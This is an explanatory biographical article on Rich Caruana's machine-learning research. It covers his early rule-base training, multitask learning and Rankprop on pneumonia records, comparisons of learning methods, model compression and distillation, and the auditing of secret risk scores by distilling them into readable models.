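# Rich Caruana: a career from multitask learning to intelligible models

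## Training, posts and present role

Rich Caruana is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which programs learn rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. He is known for three lines of work. Multitask learning trains one model on several related problems at once, and model compression trains a small, fast model to copy the predictions of a large, slow one. The third, his main focus since about 2010, is predictive models that a doctor can read and correct. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1997, taught at Cornell, and then moved to Microsoft Research.

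### Philips Laboratories and the first papers

Caruana began publishing while working in industry, a decade before his doctorate. The CSAuthors bibliography *Rich Caruana* lists at least 134 papers. The earliest listed, *The Automatic Training of Rule Bases that Use Numerical Uncertainty Representations* (1987), gives the address of Philips Laboratories in Briarcliff Manor, New York. According to a footnote, he did part of the work at GTE Government Systems in Mountain View, California.

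The paper concerns expert systems, programs made of if-then rules that a human expert dictates. Many rules carry a weight, a number for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Caruana argued that experts were uncomfortable supplying these weights and that engineers mostly ended up adjusting them by feel. He proposed letting the computer set them by steepest descent. The computer needs examples with known answers and a formula that turns the system's mistakes into one number, the error. It works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest, and repeats.

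His test system had about 50 rules, which linked features of an object to the classes it might belong to. Each confidence, or certainty factor (CF), lay between −1 and +1. For every object and every wrong class, the error grew by

(2 + CF of the wrong class − CF of the right class)²

An object adds nothing if the system gives its true class +1 and the others −1. A tie adds 4 for each wrong class, and complete confidence in the wrong answer adds 16. So the formula rewards a clear margin as well as a correct answer.

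The difficulty was computing time. With G rounds of adjustment, O examples and R rules, training takes G × O × R runs of the rule base. Each run also gets longer as rules are added, so computing time rises roughly with the square of R. Caruana brought this closer to R, or R log R, through truth maintenance, a form of bookkeeping that lets the system rerun only the rules affected by a changed weight. Training then took about two hours on a Symbolics 3670, a computer designed for the programming language Lisp, whereas a single round took several hours without the bookkeeping.

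He trained the system from three starting points: all weights at zero, an expert's first guesses, and weights the expert had refined by hand. All three trained versions beat the best hand-tuned one and performed at a level the expert had thought unattainable with such simple rules. The version that started from the expert's refined weights performed best. The result is modest because the paper has no separate score for objects kept out of training, and Caruana listed "overtraining" among the unsolved problems.

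Near the end, Caruana raised the worry that training can push a rule's weight to zero, which amounts to deleting something the expert put in. That may be right, or it may happen only because the examples included too few of the cases the expert had in mind. He wrote that training therefore bears on "accountability and trust in the final system". Nearly thirty years later he was making a similar point about hospital data.

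His papers on genetic algorithms start a year later. A genetic algorithm searches for a good solution by keeping a population of candidates, usually written as strings of 0s and 1s, and breeding new candidates from the better ones. In *Representation and Hidden Bias*, Caruana and Schaffer (1988) asked whether the way numbers are written as bits affects the search. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so moving from one to the other means changing all four bits at once, an obstacle known as a "Hamming cliff". Gray code avoids this because neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit (7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100). Gray code generally did better in their experiments. They saw the cliff as one example of a wider problem, in which the search method and the representation together create an unintended bias.

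Caruana, Eshelman and Schaffer (1989), in *Representation and Hidden Bias II*, addressed another such bias. When two parent strings swap everything beyond a single cut, distant bits are separated more often than neighbouring ones, whether or not they belong together. Their remedy, shuffle crossover, scrambles the order of the bits before the swap and restores it afterwards. Larry Eshelman was a Philips colleague; his paper *The CHC Adaptive Search Algorithm* gives the same Briarcliff Manor address. Caruana returned to the subject at least once as a doctoral student, in the 1995 paper *Removing the Genetics from the Standard Genetic Algorithm*.

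### Carnegie Mellon, UCLA and Cornell

At Carnegie Mellon, Caruana worked with Tom Mitchell, a leading figure in machine learning, and Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and Nobel laureate in economics. According to the speaker biography on the Bern Interpretable AI Symposium's *Rich Caruana* page, his thesis on multitask learning helped create interest in transfer learning, the study of how to apply what a model learns on one problem to another. His 1994 paper *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* lists his address as the School of Computer Science.

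Two years later he had a second affiliation, which his biographies omit. *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, by Caruana and de Sa, lists his affiliations as "JPRC" and Carnegie Mellon. The initials fit the Justsystem Pittsburgh Research Center, a laboratory of a Japanese software company, and Patent Leaderboard's *Richard Caruana* includes one patent that belongs to Justsystem.

After his doctorate, Caruana worked at Carnegie Mellon's Center for Learning and Discovery (CALD) and on the faculty of UCLA's medical school, though the order of the two posts is unclear. *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, by Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, places him at CALD in 2000, but the biographies give no dates for UCLA. They agree that both posts came before Cornell, where he joined the computer science faculty in 2001, according to the speaker note for his talk *Which Supervised Learning Method Works Best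 for What?*. He was an assistant professor there at the time of the talk, and his work on model compression dates from these years. The note says that he applied his methods in fields including medicine, ecology and computer architecture, and that he liked to develop algorithms alongside applications to make sure the algorithms worked in practice.

Caruana also received most of the honours listed in his biographies while he was at Cornell. On 15 June 2004 the National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty, for a project on "meta clustering". Clustering means sorting records into groups when nobody has labelled them in advance, and the project aimed to make this less laborious for users. The grant was worth $407,000, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. He won best-paper awards in 2005 with Alex Niculescu-Mizil and in 2007 with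 Daria Sorokina. In 2007 he also co-chaired KDD, one of the main data-mining conferences, with Xindong Wu. He won a third best-paper award in 2014, after moving to Microsoft, with Todd Kulesza, Saleema Amershi, Danyel Fisher and Denis Charles.

### Microsoft Research and the present role

Caruana made that move in about 2010. In a podcast episode of 30 May (Microsoft Research, 2018), he said he had come "maybe eight years ago". He described himself as an individual contributor with a lot of freedom to choose his subjects. With an intern from Cornell, he returned to a problem from graduate school, where he had trained the most accurate model for a set of pneumonia records and then advised against using it on patients. Some years into this work, his boss asked whether he was still doing it. By 2018 the wider world had begun to worry about fairness and transparency in automated decisions, and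 he guessed that these topics made up perhaps half of the group's research. He also had projects in ecology, including bird tracking.

This later work involves many people. The title slide of *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) thanks 29 collaborators by name, five of them with medical degrees. The list includes Tom Mitchell, as well as Yin Lou, Sarah Tan and Harsha Nori, who also appear in the work on compression and intelligible models.

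He was a principal researcher in 2018, and O'Reilly's conference biography, *Rich Caruana* (2019), gives the same title. By July 2024 he was a senior principal researcher, according to *Opening the "Black Box"* (Sylvia, 2024) in the *North Carolina Medical Journal*. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025), from June 2025, lists him as a co-author at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington.

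On 24 August 2025 the podcaster Arseniy Arsentyev released a two-hour conversation with Caruana. The show notes by Arsentyev (2025), in *Explainable Medical AI*, list a segment of just under eight minutes titled "Intelligible.ai: A Startup Journey". The notes contain nothing else about the company, including its founder, its product or any role for Caruana, and do not indicate whether he had left Microsoft. The June 2025 paper remains the latest dated evidence of where he works, and it predates the podcast by two months.

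### Terms from machine learning

Much of Caruana's medical work uses tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Each row might be a patient, and each column a measurement, or feature, such as age or blood pressure. Another column holds the outcome the model should predict, such as whether the patient died.

To build a model, researchers split such a table into training data, the rows from which the model learns, and test data, the rows they hold back to see how it does on new cases. They need the test data because a flexible model can overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in its training rows that do not hold in new cases. The usual advice was to avoid overfitting by keeping models small, but Caruana and colleagues found in 2000 that neural networks with far more capacity than they needed could still do well on new cases if training stopped early enough.

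Caruana has repeatedly returned to the limits of good test scores. Test data normally come from the same source as training data, so they share its peculiarities. He gave Sylvia the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. Its records contain no such patient who went without aspirin, so no model can learn from them what would happen if the aspirin stopped. Test data drawn from the same records cannot reveal this problem, because they also lack those patients.

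AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common score for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a test set has two patients who died and three who survived, which makes six pairs of one who died and one who survived. If the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died in five of the six, its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is useful when the outcome is rare. If one patient in a hundred dies, a model that predicts survival for everybody is right 99% of the time, but its AUC is only 0.5. However, AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every risk estimate leaves the score unchanged, although the estimates may now be badly wrong.

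A decision tree is about the simplest kind of model to read. It consists of a series of questions about a case, such as whether the patient is over 65 and, if so, whether the pulse is above some threshold, and each path through the questions ends in a prediction. A doctor can trace a path through a small tree by hand. Accuracy is the weak point, and Caruana opened his Cornell-era talk *Which Supervised Learning Method Works Best for What?* by asking whether trees perform well enough for anyone to want them. Researchers often get better results by combining hundreds of trees, but the combined model has no single path to follow.

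A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the output to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" layers. Training works much as it did for the 1987 rule base. The computer compares the network's answers with the correct ones, uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An expert had written each of the 50 rules in the rule base, whereas a weight inside a network usually stands for nothing a person would recognise. Networks are also much larger. In 2018 Caruana spoke of networks with hundreds of layers and tens or hundreds of millions of weights.

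Such a network is a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow how it reaches a prediction. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, put large combinations of trees in the same category. The term can mislead, because the inner workings of these models are often visible. He explained on the Microsoft Research podcast that someone with all the weights could work through the calculation by hand, painfully and slowly, and still not understand it, because its form is a poor match for how humans think. Other models, however simple, are black boxes because a company owns them and keeps them secret. Better mathematics might make the first kind understandable, but understanding the second also requires the owner's consent or some way of studying the model from outside.

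## Multitask learning at Carnegie Mellon

Caruana's doctoral work started from a weakness in training a network on one task with few examples. Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 patient records to predict who is likely to die. Many patterns in the records will fit the deaths about equally well, and the deaths alone reveal little about which patterns will hold for new patients. The network therefore needs some other basis for selecting one pattern over another, which researchers call an inductive bias.

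Researchers traditionally supplied this bias by writing down what human experts know, as in the rule bases Caruana had worked on in 1987. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1993) suggested that collecting more things for the network to predict may often be more practical. If the records also contain blood counts, a network trained to predict both deaths and blood counts will favour patterns that help with both.

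### How the method works

A single-task network has one output, which draws on a hidden layer. A multitask network has an output for each task, and all the outputs draw on the same hidden layer. For each training record, the computer calculates every output, measures the error on each task and adds the errors up:

E = E_main + λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + …

E_main is the error on the task that matters, E₁ and E₂ are the errors on the extra tasks, and each λ sets how much an extra task counts. If every λ is 0, this is ordinary training. Backpropagation then finds the gradient of each error, meaning how fast the error would rise if a particular weight rose. A weight w that leads into the shared layer moves by the sum of the gradients:

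change in w = −η × (g_main + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. A weight from the hidden layer to one output changes only in response to that output's error, so each task can still use the shared layer in its own way. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) wrote out the λ-weighted sum for a simpler method, which predicts from the most similar past cases. In networks, he adjusted the balance by giving the outputs different learning rates.

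In an invented example, the main task is to predict whether a patient will die, and the extra tasks are to predict tomorrow's white cell count and the length of stay. One shared weight links the patient's pulse to a hidden unit. The gradient for this weight is −0.1 from death, −0.4 from the white cell count and +0.2 from the length of stay. With task weights λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5 and a learning rate η = 0.1, the combined gradient is −0.1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.4, so the shared weight rises by 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the main task alone. After training, the hospital can ignore the two extra outputs, so it doesn't need tomorrow's white cell count to make a prediction for a new patient.

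### Why extra tasks help

Extra outputs might improve a network for reasons unrelated to their content, such as adding noise to the training. Caruana tested this by shuffling the extra answers among the training records, so that each patient had another patient's lab results. The extra tasks kept the same range of values but lost their connection with the main task. Performance fell to about the single-task level, which is good evidence that the benefit came from the information in the extra answers.

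Caruana traced the benefit of multitask learning to several mechanisms, all of which result from adding the tasks' gradients together. The simplest is "data amplification". If two tasks depend on the same hidden feature and each has its own random errors, the errors partly cancel and the network learns the feature better. In 1994 he had also described a version without noise, in which one task is "A or F" and the other is "not-A or F". When A is true, the first answer is true whatever F is, so that task gives no information about F. The second task gives none when A is false, so a network that learns both gets information about F from every example. Better information about a feature also makes it easier to pick out the inputs that matter for it.

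"Eavesdropping" occurs when a feature is easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another. Training on the first task puts the feature in the shared layer, where the second task can use it.

The last mechanism affects which solution a network reaches, since training starts from random weights and can settle on different ones. In one of Caruana's tests, the first task had solutions A and B and the second had A and C. Networks trained on both tasks usually settled on A. But when he made the first task strongly prefer B, the second usually settled on C instead of A. He conjectured that shared solutions also work better on new cases, but acknowledged that these tests showed only that training tends to reach them.

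Multitask learning doesn't require anyone to specify which tasks are related. Caruana trained one network on 120 artificial tasks, such as "if A is above ½, give B, otherwise C". The more variables tasks had in common, the more they relied on the same hidden units, while unrelated tasks tended to use different ones.

### Pneumonia risk and Rankprop

The main medical test used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) had died. The aim was to identify patients whose risk was low enough that doctors could consider treating them at home. Thirty measurements, such as age and pulse, were available before admission. Another 35 or so were lab results that usually arrive only after admission, too late for the decision, so other researchers had ignored them. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present* (1995), used the lab results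 as extra outputs during training.

The study also introduced a ranking method, Rankprop. Ordinary training aims at an output of 0 for each survivor and 1 for each patient who died. Two patients with almost the same measurements can therefore have opposite targets, and the network may learn a needlessly complicated function as it tries to fit both. To choose the safest patients, though, a doctor only needs them in the right order. Rankprop repeats these steps:

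1. Run all the training patients through the network and record its outputs.
2. Sort the patients with survivors first and deaths last, using the outputs to decide the order within each group.
3. Spread the ranks evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and train the network for one round with these as its targets.

For example, suppose the network's outputs are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 for three hypothetical survivors, and 0.40 and 0.70 for two patients who died. The survivors' new targets are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, and the new targets for the patients who died are 0.625 and 0.75. The riskiest survivor now has a target close to that of the less risky patient who died, which gives the network a smoother function to learn. The ranking and the network change together, and the researchers did not know under what conditions the process would converge.

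They trained on only 1,000 patients, because most fields lack such large databases, and used another 1,000 to decide when to stop training. They tested on the remaining 12,000 or so, and repeated the procedure ten times. The table shows the percentage of patients who died among those the network ranked safest. The figures for Rankprop alone come from Caruana's 1997 article.

| Patients ranked safest | Ordinary training | Rankprop alone | Rankprop with lab results as extra outputs |
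|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.40 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 1.90 | 1.44 | 1.27 |
| 30% | 2.52 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| 40% | 3.40 | 2.89 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 4.21 | 3.86 | 3.64 |

In the safest 10%, about 1,200 test patients, this means roughly 17 deaths with ordinary training and 9 with the combined method. Rankprop accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The extra tasks lowered the death rate by a further 6 to 12%, but the difference was statistically significant only in the bottom three rows, so the evidence for multitask learning is weakest for the patients a doctor would be most likely to send home.

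Results from the case-based method give some further support. With the lab results as extra tasks, it made 4 to 9% fewer errors on the same problem than the single-task version. When training data were scarce, it did about as well as the single-task version trained on 25 to 75% more patients.

### Steering from a strip of road

Caruana also tested the idea on steering, with a road simulator that Dean Pomerleau had built for research on self-driving vehicles. To save computing time, he cut each image to a single row of 32 pixels. The main task was to predict the steering direction, and the eight extra tasks included predicting the number of lanes, the positions of the road's edges and the brightness of its surface.

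The shared network had a steering error of 0.058. Separate steering networks of four sizes averaged 0.080, and the best of them reached 0.069. With the same training images, the shared network's error was therefore 28% below the average and 16% below the best. In his 1994 paper he gave these improvements as 38% and 19% because he divided the difference by the smaller, multitask error. Comparing with the best of four favours the separate networks, since he had not tuned the size of the shared one.

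His explanation was that a network trained only to steer often ignores lane markings, which are small and sometimes missing. If it also has to locate them, it must represent them in the hidden layer, where the steering output can use them. He found gains of 24% and 31% on real images from a robot's camera, where the tasks were to locate doorknobs and tell single doors from double ones. However, he had designed that problem to demonstrate the method and marked the extra features by hand with a mouse.

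### Inputs that work better as outputs

The lab results had to be outputs because they would be missing for new patients. In 1996, Caruana and de Sa asked whether some features are more useful as outputs even when they are available as inputs.

In their first example, the network receives two numbers, A and B, as strings of bits. It must learn S(A + B), where S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The extra feature is S(A − B). For random A and B, the difference is almost uncorrelated with the sum, so the feature is little use as an input. As an output, it forces the network to work out A and B from the bits, which the main task also requires. Over 50 trials, the average error was 0.0648 without the feature, 0.0647 with it as an input and 0.0631 with it as an output. The improvement from using it as an output was statistically significant but only about 2.5%.

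Noise also affected whether features worked better as inputs or outputs. When they supplied A and B directly with a little random error, the features worked best as inputs. With more error, the features became useless and then harmful as inputs, because the network passed the noise on to its answer. As outputs the features never did such harm, because the network learned a smooth curve through the noise. In a third test, which used the Gray code that Caruana had studied at Philips, the extra feature again worked better as an output once it became unreliable.

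These are artificial problems with small effects, but they help explain an earlier result. In the pneumonia study, the researchers had also tried predicting the missing lab results and using the predictions as inputs. That worked less well than using the real results as outputs, probably because the predictions were so noisy.

### When extra tasks hurt

An extra task can also make the shared layer less useful for the main task. Caruana added an output to the Rankprop network that was trained in the ordinary way to predict whether a patient would live or die. The death rate in the safest 10% of patients fell from 0.74% to 0.66%, but in the safest 50% it rose slightly, from 3.64% to 3.71%. He had expected this pattern, because ordinary training is good at recognising very safe patients and poor in the middle of the range. In another test, a robot predicted what its sensors would detect up to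 8 metres ahead. Joint training lowered the error by 11% at 8 metres but raised it by 3% at 1 metre. Neither the rise in the death rate nor the rise in error at 1 metre was statistically significant.

An extra task that starts to overfit early can also make the main task overfit, and one that learns too late doesn't help it. Caruana recommended saving a copy of the network whenever the main task reached its best score. He also warned against a small shared layer, since most tasks differ more than they overlap and need capacity of their own. He had no reliable way to tell in advance which tasks would help each other, and advised testing the method on each new problem.

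### Earlier work and transfer learning

Networks with several outputs predated Caruana's work. NETtalk, a 1986 program for reading text aloud, predicted sounds and stresses with one network, but its builders treated these as parts of a single problem. That same year, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that networks would do better on new cases if they learned the underlying regularities of a subject. Steven Suddarth and Yaser Abu-Mostafa then used outputs and error signals to give networks "hints" about what to learn. Caruana acknowledged this earlier work in his papers. He added evidence that tasks can help each other in many more ways than a hand-designed hint can, and proposed an explanation of how they do so.

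Other researchers were working on sequential transfer, in which a network learns one task and then reuses the result on the next. According to Caruana, the early work sped up learning without making it more accurate. He preferred to train tasks together because in a sequence the second task cannot help the first. For cases where the data for an old task had been lost, he suggested running the new records through the old model and using its predictions as an extra task. Model compression, his next major subject, also trains one model on the predictions of another.

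In December 1995, Caruana, Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and others organised a workshop in Colorado on transferring knowledge between learning problems. One question for discussion was how to predict whether transfer would help or hurt. Thrun and O'Sullivan took up that question at Carnegie Mellon in *Discovering Structure in Multiple Learning Tasks* (1996), using a method that groups earlier tasks and transfers knowledge only from the most similar group. Caruana was one of several people developing transfer learning, so the Bern Interpretable AI Symposium's modest claim for his thesis seems fair.

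### Current use

Developers of large language models now use a similar arrangement. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of one. In multi-token prediction, extra outputs on a shared network also predict tokens further ahead, and the training error is a weighted sum of the errors from all the outputs. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek's models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained this way. Caruana's robot, with its outputs for several distances ahead, had much the same design, although Teoh traces the language-model technique to work from 2018. In *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction* (2025), the researchers switch off the extra outputs after training, as Caruana did. Other developers keep them to draft upcoming tokens, which speeds up text generation.

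Teoh found that adding the gradients still interferes with learning the next token, because part of the gradient from the extra outputs is mostly noise. Removing that part improved next-token prediction at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion weights.

In biology, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA as input. One shared network feeds separate outputs for 5,930 kinds of measurement on human cells. The model matched or beat the best rivals in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what a genetic change does, though such comparisons do not show how much joint training contributed. Researchers also still apply multitask learning to hospital records. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative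 Missingness* (2026) describes one model trained both to choose treatments and to predict later deaths, with each task improving the other.

Predicting which tasks will help each other is still difficult. According to *Robust multi-task boosting using clustering and local ensembling* (2026), whether they do depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the training procedure, as well as on the tasks. Even tasks with an obvious connection may not help each other. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports that separate models predicted an alloy's electrical resistivity and hardness better than joint ones, although its researchers had expected shared physics to link the two properties. A network designed to learn the strength of the links between tasks learned values close to zero.

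## Model compression, from Cornell to audits with Sarah Tan

At Cornell, Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil spent several years testing which learning methods predict best. Their most accurate predictions came from combining many models, but the combinations were too slow for many uses. So Caruana trained a small model to copy a large combination. He later applied this idea to deep networks and to risk scores that companies keep secret.

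### Comparing learning methods

Several of the methods they tested combine decision trees into an ensemble, a group of models that make a joint prediction. Bagging trains each tree on a different random sample of the records and averages their predictions. A random forest also restricts each question in a tree to a random selection of features, which makes the trees differ more. Boosting trains the trees one after another, and each new tree concentrates on the cases the earlier ones got wrong. They also tested neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin.

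In *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning for ROC Area*, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2004) compared seven methods by AUC on seven problems. They tried many settings for each method, because poor settings alone can make a method look bad. Boosted trees had the best average, followed by bagged trees, neural networks and SVMs. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) tested 2,000 models on each problem for *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, a poster on the same seven methods.

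Their best-known comparison, from 2006, tested ten methods on 11 data sets, using eight measures of performance. Boosted trees with corrected probabilities came first overall, and random forests were close behind.

Two years later, Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, criticised that study. It had trained each model on only 5,000 cases, although one data set contained more than 500,000. Its eight measures mostly gave similar results, so using them all may have made the findings look more certain than they were. No data set had more than 200 features. The new tests used problems with 761 to 685,569 features, and random forests came first, followed by neural networks, boosted trees and SVMs. Eight of the ten methods scored within about 2% of each other. Boosted trees still did very well on the problems with the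 fewest features, so the 2006 ranking is a better guide to ordinary tables than to text or images.

Boosted trees needed the correction because they rank cases well but give poor probabilities. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% die. In a longer paper with the same title as the poster, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that neural networks and bagged trees were already well calibrated, and tested two corrections for methods that were not. Platt scaling passes a model's outputs through an S-shaped curve fitted to cases with known outcomes. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, but it needs more data, roughly 1,000 cases or more. If only 10 of 100 patients with an output of 0.3 died, either method would change 0.3 to about 0.1.

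*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil, 2012), which first appeared in 2005 with Caruana as co-author, reports that both calibration methods worked on boosted trees. After calibration, boosted trees gave better probabilities than SVMs, neural networks or bagged trees, even when those models were calibrated the same way.

The comparisons left the two researchers with thousands of trained models. *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (2004), by Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, described a way to build an ensemble from such a library by repeatedly adding whichever model most improves the ensemble's score. The procedure can add a mediocre model if its mistakes differ from those of the models already chosen. The user chooses the score, so the same library can yield one ensemble for AUC and another for accuracy. In the paper's AUC tests, the selected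 ensemble beat the best single model on all seven problems.

### Compressing an ensemble

An ensemble of a thousand models has to run all thousand for every prediction. In a talk from his years on the Cornell faculty, Caruana described the selected ensembles as too complex for many applications. In 2006 he, Niculescu-Mizil and Cristian Bucila published a remedy, model compression, which works as follows:

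1. Train the ensemble on the original records.
2. Gather a large number of new records, without finding out their true outcomes.
3. Run the new records through the ensemble and save its predictions.
4. Train a small neural network to reproduce those predictions.

A small network trained directly on the original records might overfit because there are too few of them. The ensemble removes that shortage by labeling as many additional records as anyone can supply.

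Where extra records are also scarce, a program can generate them. They need to resemble real ones, and choosing each column's value at random would produce impossible combinations, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. The 2006 method for this was MUNGE, and a blog post, *Model Compression and MUNGE*, gives code for it. For each record in the table, MUNGE finds the most similar other record. Then, for each column, there is a set probability that it swaps the two records' values and adds some random variation. Because the two records were already alike, the results usually stay plausible.

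*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) summarises the result: the small networks had a thousandth as many weights as the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Some did lose accuracy. Caruana told the Microsoft Research podcast that the small networks were also about a thousand times faster, and that the success had surprised his group.

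On the podcast, Caruana gave credit to a graduate student in Madison, Wisconsin, who had trained a decision tree in the early 1990s to mimic a neural network. The description fits Mark Craven, who worked on this with Jude Shavlik. Craven wanted a version of the network that people could read, while the Cornell group wanted speed.

### Hinton's distillation

The technique is now better known as distillation, the name Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave their version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They credited Caruana's group with having already shown that a single small model can learn what a large ensemble has learned. They also explained that the small model can learn from the probabilities the large one gives to wrong classes. An image classifier, for example, might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a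 far smaller chance of being a carrot. These probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other, which an ordinary label such as "car" leaves out.

The difficulty is that probabilities so close to zero barely affect training. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits z into probabilities q:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

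The temperature, T, is normally 1. Suppose the logits are 10 for car, 4 for truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, so the copy can learn almost nothing from the last two. At T = 5 they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. Distillation trains the copy at the same temperature on these softer values, then sets T back to 1. If the true labels are available, the copy can learn from them as well.

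Caruana's group had dealt with the same difficulty by matching the logits directly, and Hinton and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their method. If the large model has logits v and the copy has logits z, the error changes with z_i at the rate (q_i − p_i)/T, where p_i is the large model's softened probability. At a high temperature, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If the logits for each example also average zero, the rate becomes approximately

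(z_i − v_i) / (N T²)

for N classes. Apart from the constant, that is what minimising the squared difference between the logits would give. Lower temperatures pay less attention to very negative logits, which may be mostly noise, and they worked better when the copy was very small.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 after learning to match the large one's softened outputs. This comparison favours distillation, because the smaller network had no protection against overfitting when it was trained without distillation. Hinton and colleagues found stronger evidence when they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they adjusted one setting, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave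 to 3 on images of other digits.

The terms "distillation" and "compression" overlap in practice. The 2015 thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* uses "distillation" for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. Caruana prefers "compression" when the aim is a smaller and faster model.

### Shallow copies of deep networks

Copying also offered a way to study why deep networks, which have many hidden layers, do so well. A network with one hidden layer can in principle approximate any boundary between classes if the layer is large enough, but shallow networks are usually less accurate. In 2014 Caruana and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto trained deep networks, then trained shallow ones to match their logits. On TIMIT, a standard speech-recognition test, some of the copies were as accurate as deep networks with the same number of weights. The same shallow networks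 did worse when they learned from the original labels, so they could evidently represent a good solution that ordinary training had failed to find.

Their results on images were weaker. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the shallow copy reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the best deep network and 89.0% for the ensemble it copied. The copy needed 70 million weights, about 30 times as many as the deep network. It also included a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image and so can detect an edge wherever it appears.

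Urban and colleagues, with Caruana as the senior author, returned to CIFAR-10 in a paper whose final version appeared in 2017. They trained 129 deep networks and combined 16 of them into an ensemble that was 93.8% accurate. They used an automated search to tune each kind of model they trained to copy the ensemble, because a failed copy would mean little if its settings were bad. The table shows how accurate the copies were.

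| Layers in the copy | 1 million weights | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 2 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The abstract answers the question in the title with "Yes, they do." No copy without convolution reached 75% accuracy, and giving these copies a fourth or fifth layer made them slightly worse. Depth mattered too, since the smallest copy with two convolutional layers beat the largest with one. The 2014 finding therefore holds for speech, where convolution matters less, but does not extend to images at a comparable size.

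Copying still helped a network with 10 million weights and one convolutional layer, which scored 84.6% when trained on labels and 87.3% when trained as a copy. With four such layers the gain shrank to 0.8 points, but that copy scored almost as high as the best single deep network, which had eight convolutional layers and scored 92.8%.

### Auditing secret risk scores

Caruana had begun to work on readable models in the early 2010s, and this gave copying another purpose, because a readable copy of a black-box model might reveal what the original does, as Craven's trees had. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to scores whose owners do not disclose how the scores work. Sarah Tan was at Cornell and did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. Her co-authors were Caruana, Giles Hooker of Cornell and Yin Lou, then at Ant Financial. According to ML Anthology's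 *Caruana, Rich*, she and Caruana published together again in 2020 and 2023, on explanations of black-box models.

The method needs a table of people with their features, scores and later outcomes, but no access to the scoring system. The researchers train one model to predict the score and a second, on the same people and features, to predict the real outcome. Both models add up a separate curve for each feature, so subtracting the outcome model's curve for age from the score model's shows the ages at which the score departs from the outcomes. A positive difference means that the score assigns more risk than the outcomes support. Some scores first have to be rescaled to match real risk, which the researchers did with a relative of isotonic regression.

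They checked the method on scores they knew something about. One was a formula for the risk that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three features. The copy recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The Chicago Police Department had released 16 features for its score of a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, and said it used eight. The copy depended on those eight and hardly at all on the rest, which included race and sex. The unused features did help the outcome model, so the department had apparently given up some accuracy by leaving them out.

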